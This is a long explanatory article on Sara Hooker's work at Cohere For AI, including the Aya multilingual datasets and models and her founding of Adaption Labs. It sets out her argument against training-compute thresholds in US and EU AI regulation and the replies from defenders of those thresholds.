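# Sara Hooker, Cohere For AI and the Case Against Compute Thresholds

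## Who is Sara Hooker, and what did Cohere For AI do?

Sara Hooker is a machine learning researcher who led Cohere For AI, the nonprofit research lab of the Canadian AI company Cohere, from its launch in June 2022 until September 2025. Under Hooker, the lab built Aya, a series of open datasets and language models for languages that most AI developers had neglected. Hooker had also spent years trying to get more out of smaller models before entering the debate on AI regulation in July 2024 with an essay against compute thresholds. These thresholds place extra legal duties on a model, or on its developer, once the computing power used to train it passes a set amount.

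Hooker grew up in Mozambique, Eswatini, Kenya and Liberia, and went to a middle school in Mozambique that taught only in Portuguese, according to a profile in Fortune. She went to college in Minnesota hoping for a job at the World Bank, and came to machine learning later, while working in the San Francisco Bay Area. There she also founded Delta Analytics, whose volunteers do data work for nonprofits. In 2017 she joined Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. The launch statement of Cohere For AI (2022) describes her research there as aiming to make models "interpretable, compact, fair, and robust", beyond scoring well on headline measures. One way to make a model compact is pruning, which removes parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that the model can do without.

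In her best-known work from those years, the essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argued that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. For example, most of the algorithms behind deep neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them poorly. The field took off only after researchers in the 2000s began using graphics chips designed for video games.

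### How the lab worked

Cohere For AI grew out of for.ai, a volunteer collaboration that friends, classmates and engineers started in 2017 to bring beginners together with experienced researchers. Two of its founders, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang, later co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. In June 2022 the company revived the group as a nonprofit lab led by Hooker. She told VentureBeat that people usually enter the field by earning a series of degrees, typically in places with few points of entry. She would consider the lab a success if a talented engineer somewhere with no access to the field joined one of its programmes.

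The lab had a research staff and an open community of volunteers. Senior staff worked in Germany, Denmark, the United States, Brazil and Colombia. Cohere Labs, as the lab has been called since April 2025, says the community now has 4,500 members from 150 countries. The Scholars Program gave newcomers mentors from the staff and access to the lab's computing infrastructure. The lab's programmes were free for participants. Besides Aya, the lab published research on efficiency, the safety of models across languages and flaws in a popular chatbot ranking.

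Cohere paid for all this work. VentureBeat reported "a distinct separation" between the company and the lab, meant to protect the lab's independence, but all the lab's Aya language models of 2024 drew on Cohere's commercial models, either as a source of training text or as the starting point.

### Three thousand contributors

Aya began in January 2023 as a project of the open community. Cohere For AI's history of the lab, *Accelerating multilingual AI through open science*, calls Aya "as much a protest against how research is done" as a technical contribution. The technical problem was a shortage of data. Pretraining, the first round of training, only teaches a language model to predict text. To make the model follow instructions, developers then train it on prompts paired with good answers, which is called instruction fine-tuning. Nearly all such pairs were in English.

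*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project collected pairs in other languages. Over eight months, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered on a website built for the project, and nearly half of the site's users accessed it by phone. The project accepted anyone fluent in a language, and many contributors had no background in AI, although Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, calls them computer scientists.

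Contributors could write a new prompt and answer in their own language, preferably reflecting local culture or history. They could also edit an existing pair, often a machine translation from English, or rate other people's edits. Editors reviewed the new pairs and raters reviewed the edited ones, so speakers of a language checked one another's work. Contributors earned two leaderboard points for a new pair and up to three for an edit. Halfway through, the organisers added a quality score based on peer ratings, and answers became much longer.

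The final dataset excludes languages with fewer than 50 contributions and edited pairs in which the editor changed fewer than five characters. It contains 204,114 pairs, 138,844 of them new, in 65 languages. Thirty-one of the languages are low-resource, meaning that little digital text exists in them.

The pairs were spread very unevenly across languages, with 14,597 in Malagasy and 79 in Kurdish. In 12 languages the five most active people supplied every pair, and a single volunteer produced all the Zulu, as another did all the Sindhi. Quality in the smallest languages therefore depended on the habits of one or two people. One prolific contributor, with 3,684 entries in three languages, misread the format and pasted in passages of text with their continuations instead of questions and answers.

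The project used this handmade data as the core of the much larger Aya Collection, which has 513 million examples in 114 languages. Fluent speakers wrote templates that turned 44 existing datasets into instructions, and the project machine-translated 19 more into 101 languages.

### The first Aya model

In *Aya Model*, Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) built the first model, often called Aya-101, on mT5, a 13-billion-parameter Google model. They conceded that mT5 was old and weaker than newer models. But its pretraining had covered 101 languages, more than any other open generative model's, and models adapt badly to languages that are introduced only in fine-tuning.

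They then fine-tuned mT5 on 25 million examples. They tried three mixtures and chose one in which 70 percent of the examples were machine translations and 10 percent came from the volunteers' dataset. To reach 10 percent, they had to show the model each volunteer example about a dozen times. Almost a quarter of the mixture was answers to English prompts, generated by Cohere's commercial model, Command, and then translated into 93 languages. Cohere's terms of use forbid training on Command's output, but the lab received a special exception.

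The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on four sets of tasks left out of the fine-tuning and on a translated version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The comparison models were the open multilingual models of 2022 and 2023, plus mT0x, which the Aya team trained as a control.

| Model | Parameters | Languages | Unseen tasks | Multilingual MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-101 | 13 billion | 101 | 73.9 | 37.3 |
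| mT0x | 13 billion | 101 | 65.8 | 30.8 |
| mT0 | 13 billion | 46 | 72.9 | 31.5 |
| BLOOMZ | 176 billion | 46 | 65.5 | not tested |
| Bactrian-X | 13 billion | 52 | 47.3 | not tested |

The comparison with mT0x is the cleanest. Aya-101 and mT0x both start from mT5 and cover the same languages, so the eight-point gap comes from the fine-tuning data. BLOOMZ has more than 13 times as many parameters as mT0x but did no better. Hooker would later use results like this to argue against judging models by size. On MMLU, where guessing scores about 25 percent, Aya-101 did best, but all the models scored poorly.

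Aya-101 was an advance on the open multilingual models of its day, but its writing was clumsy. Paid annotators in seven languages preferred its answers to those of mT0 and mT0x 77 percent of the time on average. GPT-4, acting as judge in ten languages, preferred them to mT0's 87 percent of the time and to mT0x's 86 percent. Üstün and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was partly rewarding length, since Aya-101's answers averaged 310 characters and mT0's averaged 49. In English, GPT-4 preferred the answers of Bactrian-X, whose base model had been trained mainly on English. The annotators also complained that Aya-101's answers had loops, factual errors and, especially in Russian and Serbian, bad grammar.

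### From 101 languages to 23, and back up to 70

The languages in a multilingual model share a fixed number of parameters. Small languages benefit at first from sharing a model with related ones, but beyond some point each added language lowers performance on the rest. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. mT0x looks like a clear example, since it covers 101 languages to mT0's 46 and its accuracy is seven points lower.

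Üstün and colleagues blamed the data instead. More than half of mT0x's training examples came from a handful of datasets that were of little use when repeated. With a better mixture, Aya-101 covered as many languages as mT0x and still slightly outperformed mT0. That is good evidence that better data can offset the curse during fine-tuning. It is not evidence about pretraining, because all three models were built on mT5, which was pretrained in 101 languages, and they inherited whatever it had lost by covering so many.

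The lab's next model, Aya 23, covers only 23 languages, spoken by about half of the world's population. Aryabumi, Dang and colleagues released it in May 2024 in versions with 8 and 35 billion parameters. The abstract of their paper, *Aya 23* (2024), calls the model an experiment in "depth vs breadth", giving more capacity to fewer languages. According to *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026), the team had realised that adding languages in bulk was hurting performance. Aya 23 beat Aya-101 and widely used open models such as Gemma and Mistral. But the lab had also replaced mT5 with a much stronger base model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over Aya-101 came from covering fewer languages.

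Narrowing the model to 23 languages meant dropping Malagasy, the largest language in the volunteers' dataset, along with Zulu and Yoruba. The licence also became stricter than Aya-101's, which lets anyone use the model commercially. Maginative's *Aya 23 is a New State-of-the-Art, Multilingual, Open Weights Model from Cohere* noted that Aya 23's terms rule out commercial use.

Aya Expanse followed on 24 October 2024, with the same number of languages and sizes of 8 and 32 billion parameters. It started from Cohere's Command models and added three techniques. Data arbitrage draws training examples from whichever of several stronger models suits the language. Preference training pushes a model towards the answers that judges like better, here in many languages at once. Model merging averages the parameters of separately trained versions. *Aya Expanse* (Dang and colleagues, 2024) reported that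 the 32-billion model narrowly beat Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has twice as many parameters, winning 54.0 percent of comparisons. The test prompts were written in English and translated into the other languages. *Hearing to Translate* (2025), an outside study of speech translation, chose Aya Expanse over Google's Gemma 3 27B because it did better across more language pairs. In March 2025 the lab added Aya Vision, which answers questions about images in 23 languages, and offered its models free on WhatsApp because so many people in Africa use it.

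The newest branch of the Aya family, Tiny Aya (2026), widens its coverage again. It has 3.35 billion parameters and supports more than 70 languages, according to *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), which uses it to study reasoning across languages. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), an audit of 23 model releases, found the Aya family the most transparent about its multilingual testing. But when *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared Tiny Aya with other models of up to 9 billion parameters, it leaned strongly towards the best-resourced languages and underperformed on the rest, which the project set out to serve. Some of the other models were more than twice its size, which put it at a disadvantage. In 2026, the Aya line matters more as an open, well-documented research tool than as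 a leader in performance.

### The handover and Adaption Labs

Hooker announced her departure in the summer of 2025 and stayed through September to oversee applications to the Scholars Program. Cohere promoted Marzieh Fadaee to succeed her. Fadaee was a staff research scientist at the lab and had co-authored the papers on the Aya dataset and the first Aya model. According to BetaKit's *Marzieh Fadaee promoted to head of Cohere Labs*, Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer and the former head of Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, would oversee Cohere Labs. Pineau also directs Cohere's product development, so the nonprofit now reports to an executive with commercial duties.

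Hooker left with Sudip Roy, Cohere's senior director of inference (the running of trained models). Hemmadi (2025) reported the launch of their new company, Adaption Labs, on 7 October 2025 in *Former Cohere executives launch startup Adaption Labs*. The company is based in San Francisco, with Hooker as chief executive and Roy as chief technology officer. In February 2026 it raised $50 million in seed funding, led by Emergence Capital Partners, and declined to disclose its valuation. Hooker told Kahn that she wanted models that keep learning in use without costly retraining. One method leaves the parameters unchanged and adjusts the model's behaviour as it answers, for instance by switching in small add-on models suited to the question.

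The company's AutoScientist, launched in May 2026, is more conventional and automates ordinary fine-tuning, according to *Adaption aims big with AutoScientist*, a page by Mozilla Ventures, one of Adaption's investors. Adaption has also worked on multilingual data, as Aya did. It told AI Engineer, a conference organiser, that in a 2026 pilot with AI Singapore its platform generated about 750,000 training samples in five Southeast Asian languages or regional variants within a month. Through Adaption, Hooker now has a financial stake in the view that efficiency will beat size, which she did not have in this form when she wrote against compute thresholds in 2024.

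### How regulators count computing power

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. (FLOPS, with a final S, usually means operations per second, which is the speed of a chip.) For most language models a simple rule gives a good estimate:

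training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up a model's training text. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, the largest openly available model of mid-2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so Llama's was about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The same rule gives at most 8 × 10^22 FLOP for the pretraining of mT5, the base of Aya-101, nearly 500 times less. Cohere has not disclosed how much text it used to train Aya Expanse, but a model with 32 billion parameters would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

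By the summer of 2024, the United States and the European Union had both set thresholds on this scale. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of its safety tests. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the European threshold and a little more than a third of the American one.

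## Why does Hooker think compute is a poor guide to risk?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the American and European thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She gave three reasons. Developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same training compute. The laws do not say exactly which operations count. And nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which amount of compute, or therefore know where to set the threshold.

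Hooker accepts that scale makes some harms worse. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text, and they memorise more rare details from their training data, which can leak private information. But researchers have found both effects in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. When she wrote, no released model met the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the European threshold of 10^25 would cover only a handful. She concluded that both governments were guarding against future dangers, and objected that neither had justified its choice of number.

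### Getting more from the same compute

A developer who removes duplicates and poor text from the training data can use fewer FLOP without losing performance. Instruction fine-tuning and preference training then improve the model with little extra compute, as does distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one.

Hooker particularly emphasizes architecture, the basic design of the network. A new architecture can change how capable a model becomes with a given amount of compute, as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) did. She expects another such change because current networks learn inefficiently. They learn common patterns early in training, and much of the benefit of extra size comes from learning rare ones. Developers are therefore building enormous models to learn a small part of the data.

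Her main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models by their average score on a set of tests. Hooker took the best model of up to 13 billion parameters submitted each day. Within two years, the average of these daily best scores rose from 38.59 to 77.15 percent, and a growing number of larger models scored lower than the best small one.

She also gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B "easily" outperforms Falcon 180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates with more than 20 times as many parameters. Her own lab's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, a model built by an international group of volunteer researchers, despite having 4.5 percent as many parameters. The essay gives no scores for either comparison.

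### Parameters are not compute

All these comparisons sort models by parameter count, while the laws count FLOP. A small model can use more training compute than a large one if it trains on enough text. The table estimates training compute at six operations per parameter per token, using the sizes and token counts that the developers published. It adds Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that Hooker also lists as beating Falcon.

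| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 13 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |

Llama-3 8B is much smaller than BLOOM but used almost twice as much compute, so a regulator who counted FLOP would have expected it to outperform BLOOM. The same may be true of Aya 23 8B, which would have used more compute than BLOOM if it was trained on more than about 8 trillion tokens. Cohere has not published the actual number. The BLOOM example is therefore good evidence against judging models by size, but it does not show that compute is misleading.

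Falcon does support Hooker's argument. It used five times as much compute as Llama-3 8B and nearly twice as much as Gemma 2 27B, but performed worse than both. Llama-3 8B was released only seven months after Falcon.

The leaderboard trend is harder to interpret. Anyone could submit a model, and Hooker compares the best small model with every large one, including weak ones. As more models are submitted and the best small model's score rises, it will beat more large models even if the best large models stay ahead. The tests also had flaws. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found 42 percent of questions invalid on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the leaderboard used. Such errors make gaps of a few points meaningless, but they are very unlikely to double a score.

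A more basic limitation is that the small models were catching up with older large ones. A regulator can learn from this how fast an ability spreads, but little about where it first appears. Better data and fine-tuning also improve large models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, is far stronger than the 8-billion-parameter version from the same family. A government that wants early warning of a new ability would still do best to watch the largest training runs. To find out who will have the same ability two years later, it has to look at much smaller runs as well, and Hooker's evidence for this is strong.

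### What the FLOP count leaves out

Hooker acknowledges that FLOP has practical advantages. The number of operations is the same whatever chips a developer uses, and the few cloud companies that host most training could estimate it for their customers. But the count doesn't measure what the operations achieved. Two models can have the same total even if only one has had safety training, and the law would put both in the same tier.

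It can also be unclear whose operations to add up. Developers often publish a model after pretraining, and others download it and train it further. Hooker points out that such base models are the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The total becomes harder to track each time a model passes to a new developer. Some projects spread training over many participants' machines, which may make the total impossible to trace.

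Another of her examples is the mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some of the model's parameters. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has about 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion for any one token. The simple rule gives a compute estimate 3.6 times higher with the larger number. Hooker recommends counting the compute of all the experts. A regulator could settle the matter with a sentence of guidance, because the chips performed a definite number of operations, and the 13 billion figure gives a good estimate of that total.

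Guidance would help less with systems that combine several models. A company may pass a request through a chain of models, or let AI agents work together and use outside tools. Each model may be harmless and well under the threshold even when the whole system is dangerous. Adding up all their training compute could cause the opposite error by putting a harmless chain of weak models over the threshold.

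A single compute threshold also affects different kinds of model unequally. Models for code and biology tend to need less compute than general language models, while multilingual models need more with each added language. Hooker worries that a threshold could penalise developers who serve many languages, though the Aya models were too small for this to be much of a risk.

The American order set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general one. By July 2024 one model had exceeded it sixfold and many others were within a factor of ten. Hooker saw no sign that these models were more dangerous than earlier ones and suggested that the threshold was too low. This was her judgement, as she did not test their risk, but the order had offered no evidence for its threshold either. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold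 by keeping biological data below half of the training data. The model would then be subject to the general threshold, whatever it could do.

### Computing power spent after training

Inference-time compute turned out to be the most important omission. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best. It can also look up documents it never saw in training. All of this takes computing power, but none of it adds to the training total. Hooker cites a 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that such techniques can improve a model as much as increasing its training compute 5 to 20 times.

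AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, is an older example of how large the effect can be. It searched through possible continuations before choosing each move, and reached a rating of 5,185, far above any human player. The same trained network, with the same training compute, scored 3,055 without the search, roughly the level of a human professional.

In September 2024, two months after the essay, OpenAI announced o1, the first of the reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord drew out the consequences for regulation. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for the combined effect, measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

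effective orders of magnitude = pretraining orders of magnitude + 0.7 × inference orders of magnitude

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP has used a hundredth of the compute set by the American threshold. If its user then uses 10,000 times the usual compute on an answer, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

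Ord names several limits to the rule. Many techniques stop benefiting from more inference after a certain amount, although laboratories were quickly raising that amount. OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the small model o1-mini. Extra inference helps most with long tasks and with problems whose solutions can be checked, such as those in mathematics and programming. It is also expensive, because with a hundredfold increase in inference the same chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks. But that expense is little protection if a user needs a very strong answer to just one question.

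Ord considers adding inference to the compute that the law counts, but sees a serious difficulty. A training threshold applies to a model's total, which is fixed once training ends, whereas inference compute depends on what each user does with the model. Lawmakers could instead set a lower training threshold for models prepared for long reasoning, though this would make the rule more complicated.

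Measurements since then fit the argument. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). A compute threshold would still capture some of this progress, because reinforcement learning is itself training and adds to the FLOP count.

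The best models also differ in how much compute they use at inference. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on a broad index in September 2026. Argon produced an average of 62,000 tokens per task and Astra 27,000. Token counts are only a rough guide to compute, because a larger model uses more compute per token. Still, they show how much a score can depend on decisions made after pretraining, which is why this part of Hooker's diagnosis has held up best.

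### Predicting errors and predicting abilities

Supporters of scale often point to scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's error from its size and data. A well-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token of a text, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to real training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues put α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. If a developer multiplies compute by ten and divides the increase evenly between parameters and training tokens, the terms containing N and D each fall by about 30 percent.

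The formula does not cover abilities such as writing malicious code or deceiving a user. Lower error usually comes with greater ability, and Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that GPT-3 wrote visibly better text than GPT-2, as well as scoring better on a technical measure. But which new abilities will come with a drop in error cannot be predicted from the size of the drop.

Steady progress can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it completes the task 11 percent of the time. Its success rate on the whole task rises to 35 percent at 90 percent accuracy per step, and to 90 percent at 99 percent accuracy. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023), which Hooker cites, argues that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If so,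 better measures would make some abilities easier to foresee than Hooker suggests.

Hooker also argues that scaling laws rest on little data. Each data point is a whole trained model, and training is expensive, so researchers often work with fewer than 100 points, and fits on so few can be fragile. Besiroglu and colleagues re-examined DeepMind's data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got different exponents, 0.35 and 0.37. Policymakers also want forecasts several orders of magnitude ahead, where small errors in the exponents have larger effects.

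Hooker does mention one exception, which is that performance at writing code has followed a fairly regular curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute. Code is closely related to cyberattacks, one of the dangers governments worry about most, so forecasting may be more reliable in an area where it matters a good deal.

Broad measures of ability have also been fairly regular. The evaluation group METR measures time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that time horizons and compute have both grown exponentially since 2019. The two trends alone cannot show that compute caused the gains, since algorithms improved over the same years. But Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that spending on compute also speeds up the search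 for better algorithms. If so, the algorithmic improvements Hooker contrasts with compute depend partly on compute.

Hooker's argument is therefore strong against the claim that science supports a threshold at exactly 10^25 or 10^26. It is weaker against monitoring large models in general, because if nobody knows what the next tenfold increase in compute will bring, that is also a reason to examine the result carefully.

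### Is scaling running out?

Hooker has since gone further and argued that the returns from ever larger models are fading. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, an essay published by early 2026, she expects future progress to come from inference-time compute, synthetic data and better ways for people to work with AI. She also argues that the race for compute has shut universities out of AI research. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, quotes her as writing that less reliable gains from compute make computer scientists' work "interesting again". Hooker's essay reuses the Falcon and BLOOM pairs, so the problem with counting parameters applies to it too.

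In February 2026, while announcing funding for a company built on that view, Hooker told Kahn that few laboratories would keep making their models four times larger every year, mainly because of "saturation in the architecture". Later that year, in the talk summarised as *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning* (2026), she predicted more narrowly that leading laboratories would not increase the size of their pretrained models another fourfold under the current architecture. A listener objected that small models often learn from large ones, which somebody has to pay to train. Hooker accepted that the best models remain large and said that very large ones may still do better on rare kinds of task, but she questioned whether those gains justify the cost.

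Others have similar doubts about scaling. Ord cites reports from late 2024 that leading laboratories had gained little from pretraining models much larger than GPT-4, possibly because they were running out of good text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, expects a new "age of research" from 2026. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he thinks that scaling up another hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

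Frontier results from late 2026 do not look like a plateau. Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall acceleration of AI research from automation. The news site Decrypt reported that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and to organisational investment. This is a developer's explanation of its own success and does not separate pretraining from other uses of compute, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that adding compute no longer improves models.

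Companies are also still investing in compute. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Alphabet, Google's parent, announced its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. But spending can continue after returns begin to fall, and it can slow for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown because larger projects take longer and investors will want to see results before funding the next one. That would limit how much compute developers use, even if each extra operation were as valuable as before.

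Hooker's prediction about model size could still prove right, though outsiders will struggle to check it while the leading laboratories keep their parameter counts secret. Even if it does, training compute could keep growing. Developers usually increase parameters and training text together, so a model four times larger takes about 16 times as much compute. But they can also keep the size fixed and use more compute by training on more text or doing more reinforcement learning. Meta, for example, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. A threshold in FLOP would count that extra compute, which a limit on parameters would miss.

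## What did Hooker propose instead, and how have defenders and lawmakers answered?

Hooker proposed replacing fixed thresholds with ones that change as new models come out and that combine several measures of risk, which could still include training compute. Researchers who defend compute thresholds accept much of this, but want governments to count compute first and test for dangerous abilities afterwards. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have kept fixed thresholds but added other criteria and clearer rules for counting compute.

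### A line that moves

Hooker recommends a dynamic threshold that directs audits to the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year. The relationship between compute and performance changes every year, she argues, so a fixed number of FLOP will soon be out of date. Hospitals, by contrast, can give extra care to every baby below a fixed birth weight because the spread of birth weights will hardly change in ten years. She bases her proposal on the European Union's poverty line, which is 60 percent of median disposable income, adjusted for household size, and therefore rises with incomes.

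She also expects that, under her proposal, regulators would audit models already in use instead of waiting for future ones to cross a compute threshold, and new safety institutes would gain experience from a predictable number of audits each year. She suggests comparing only similar models, for instance by ranking biology models separately from general-purpose ones.

The number of audits is less predictable than Hooker suggests. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year and the regulator audits the top 5 percent, which is five models. If the regulator also counts 300 minor models, such as hobbyists' fine-tuned versions, the top 5 percent of the 400 is 20 models, so 15 weaker models face an audit along with the original five. Hugging Face hosts more than a million models, and 5 percent of a million is 50,000. Someone would first have to decide which models to rank, and that decision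 would affect the number of audits as much as the percentage does.

The poverty line also differs from a percentile because it is a fraction of the median, so the number of people below it can rise or fall. A top-5-percent rule always selects 5 percent of models, whether all of them are harmless or half are dangerous. Some dangers do not depend on rank. Hooker cites the drink-driving limit as a successful fixed line, and it makes sense because a given amount of alcohol impairs a driver however much other people drink. Similarly, a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon could still do so after stronger models had pushed it out of the top 5 percent.

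Timing is another difficulty, because a regulator can rank a year's models only after their release, when anyone may already have downloaded the open ones. The regulator could instead use one year's models to set the next year's threshold, much as the US government adjusts a consumer credit threshold for inflation each year. That would work for training compute, which a developer can estimate before training begins, but not for test scores, which require a finished model.

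### What would go into a risk index?

Hooker gives no formula for her risk index. She suggests combining a measure of general performance with specialised tests for the dangers a government cares about, such as tests of biological knowledge if it fears bioweapons. The mix could change as governments' concerns change. She wants governments to announce which risks a threshold is meant to catch, because otherwise nobody can choose suitable tests or judge whether the threshold is worth the staff time it takes.

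A regulator would also have to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a biology model ranks above 95 percent of models on dangerous biological knowledge, 40 percent on general ability and 30 percent on compute. Its average is 55, well below that of a chatbot that ranks above 80 percent on all three. An index that averaged the scores would miss the model that a government worried about bioweapons most needs to see. Flagging every model that ranks near the top on any one measure would catch it, but would require more audits.

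For general performance, Hooker suggested a ranking of answers to open-ended questions and cited Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In April 2025 she and colleagues at Cohere Labs and several universities published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of about two million of these comparisons. They found that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, a typical random error of 10 points per score would have made the highest score about 20 points too high on average.

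The large companies also received more of the site's data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI got 20.4 percent and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open models together got 29.7 percent. This data is valuable for training. When the researchers raised its share of a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said any developer could ask to test more models. Cohere competes in the ranking, so its lab had an interest in the result, but the operators did not deny that private testing took place.

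The study weakens one component of Hooker's index. If such a ranking were also used to choose models for audit, a developer could avoid scrutiny by deliberately making its model perform badly.

### The case for counting compute first

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) is the fullest defence of the thresholds. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Hooker had thanked Heim for comments on a draft of her essay. They propose using compute as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the government and test the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needs.

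They argue that compute suits this job for several reasons:

- More compute generally brings greater abilities, and with them greater risks.
- Developers can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before training.
- Cloud companies can check the figure without learning trade secrets.
- Training costs rise with compute, so the line mostly spares small firms.
- With a given training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the line usually gets a weaker model.

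Heim and Koessler thought Hooker had raised real problems but misjudged what the thresholds were for. President Biden's order required reports on models above its compute threshold but did not ban or restrict them. The European rules also require developers to reduce risks. Heim and Koessler would allow precautionary safeguards at a compute threshold, provided the government can lift them if they prove unnecessary.

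Some defenders of compute thresholds concede that tests of a model's abilities track risk better than training compute does. They say the same of effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms. But both are harder to measure, and tests come too late to serve as a first filter. They suggest keeping the compute threshold and adding tests to identify the most capable models and user numbers to identify the most widely used ones.

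Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in autumn 2024, also argues that if governments dropped compute and measured dangerous abilities directly, every new model would need expensive tests, including thousands that almost certainly pose no such danger. OpenAI and Google could afford this, but many startups could not. The objection applies to Hooker's index too, because a regulator cannot identify the top 5 percent on a test without scoring the other models. She could answer that cheap automated tests would be enough for the ranking, with expensive ones reserved for the models at the top, but her essay does not work out such a procedure.

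Who pays also matters for Cohere, Hooker's employer at the time. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from April 2024, used a Cohere model as evidence, reporting that it outperformed the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of the parameters. Cohere's largest model when Hooker wrote, Command R+, had 104 billion parameters and would have needed about 16 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold. Cohere sells efficient models, so it gains from the message that size matters less than people think. But a compute threshold would probably have spared Cohere while burdening its larger rivals, and an index based on performance might have covered its models. Hooker's criticism of scale therefore served Cohere's commercial interest more clearly than her proposed replacement did.

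How much a poor proxy matters depends on what happens to developers who cross the compute threshold. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on an ingredient, from rules about how they go about it, such as a required nutrition label. They agree with Hooker that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, and would want a government to weigh the benefits and drawbacks carefully before restricting a model's use. But if crossing the threshold only means registering the model, the worst result of a mistake is unnecessary paperwork for some company. In return, the government learns who is building the largest models.

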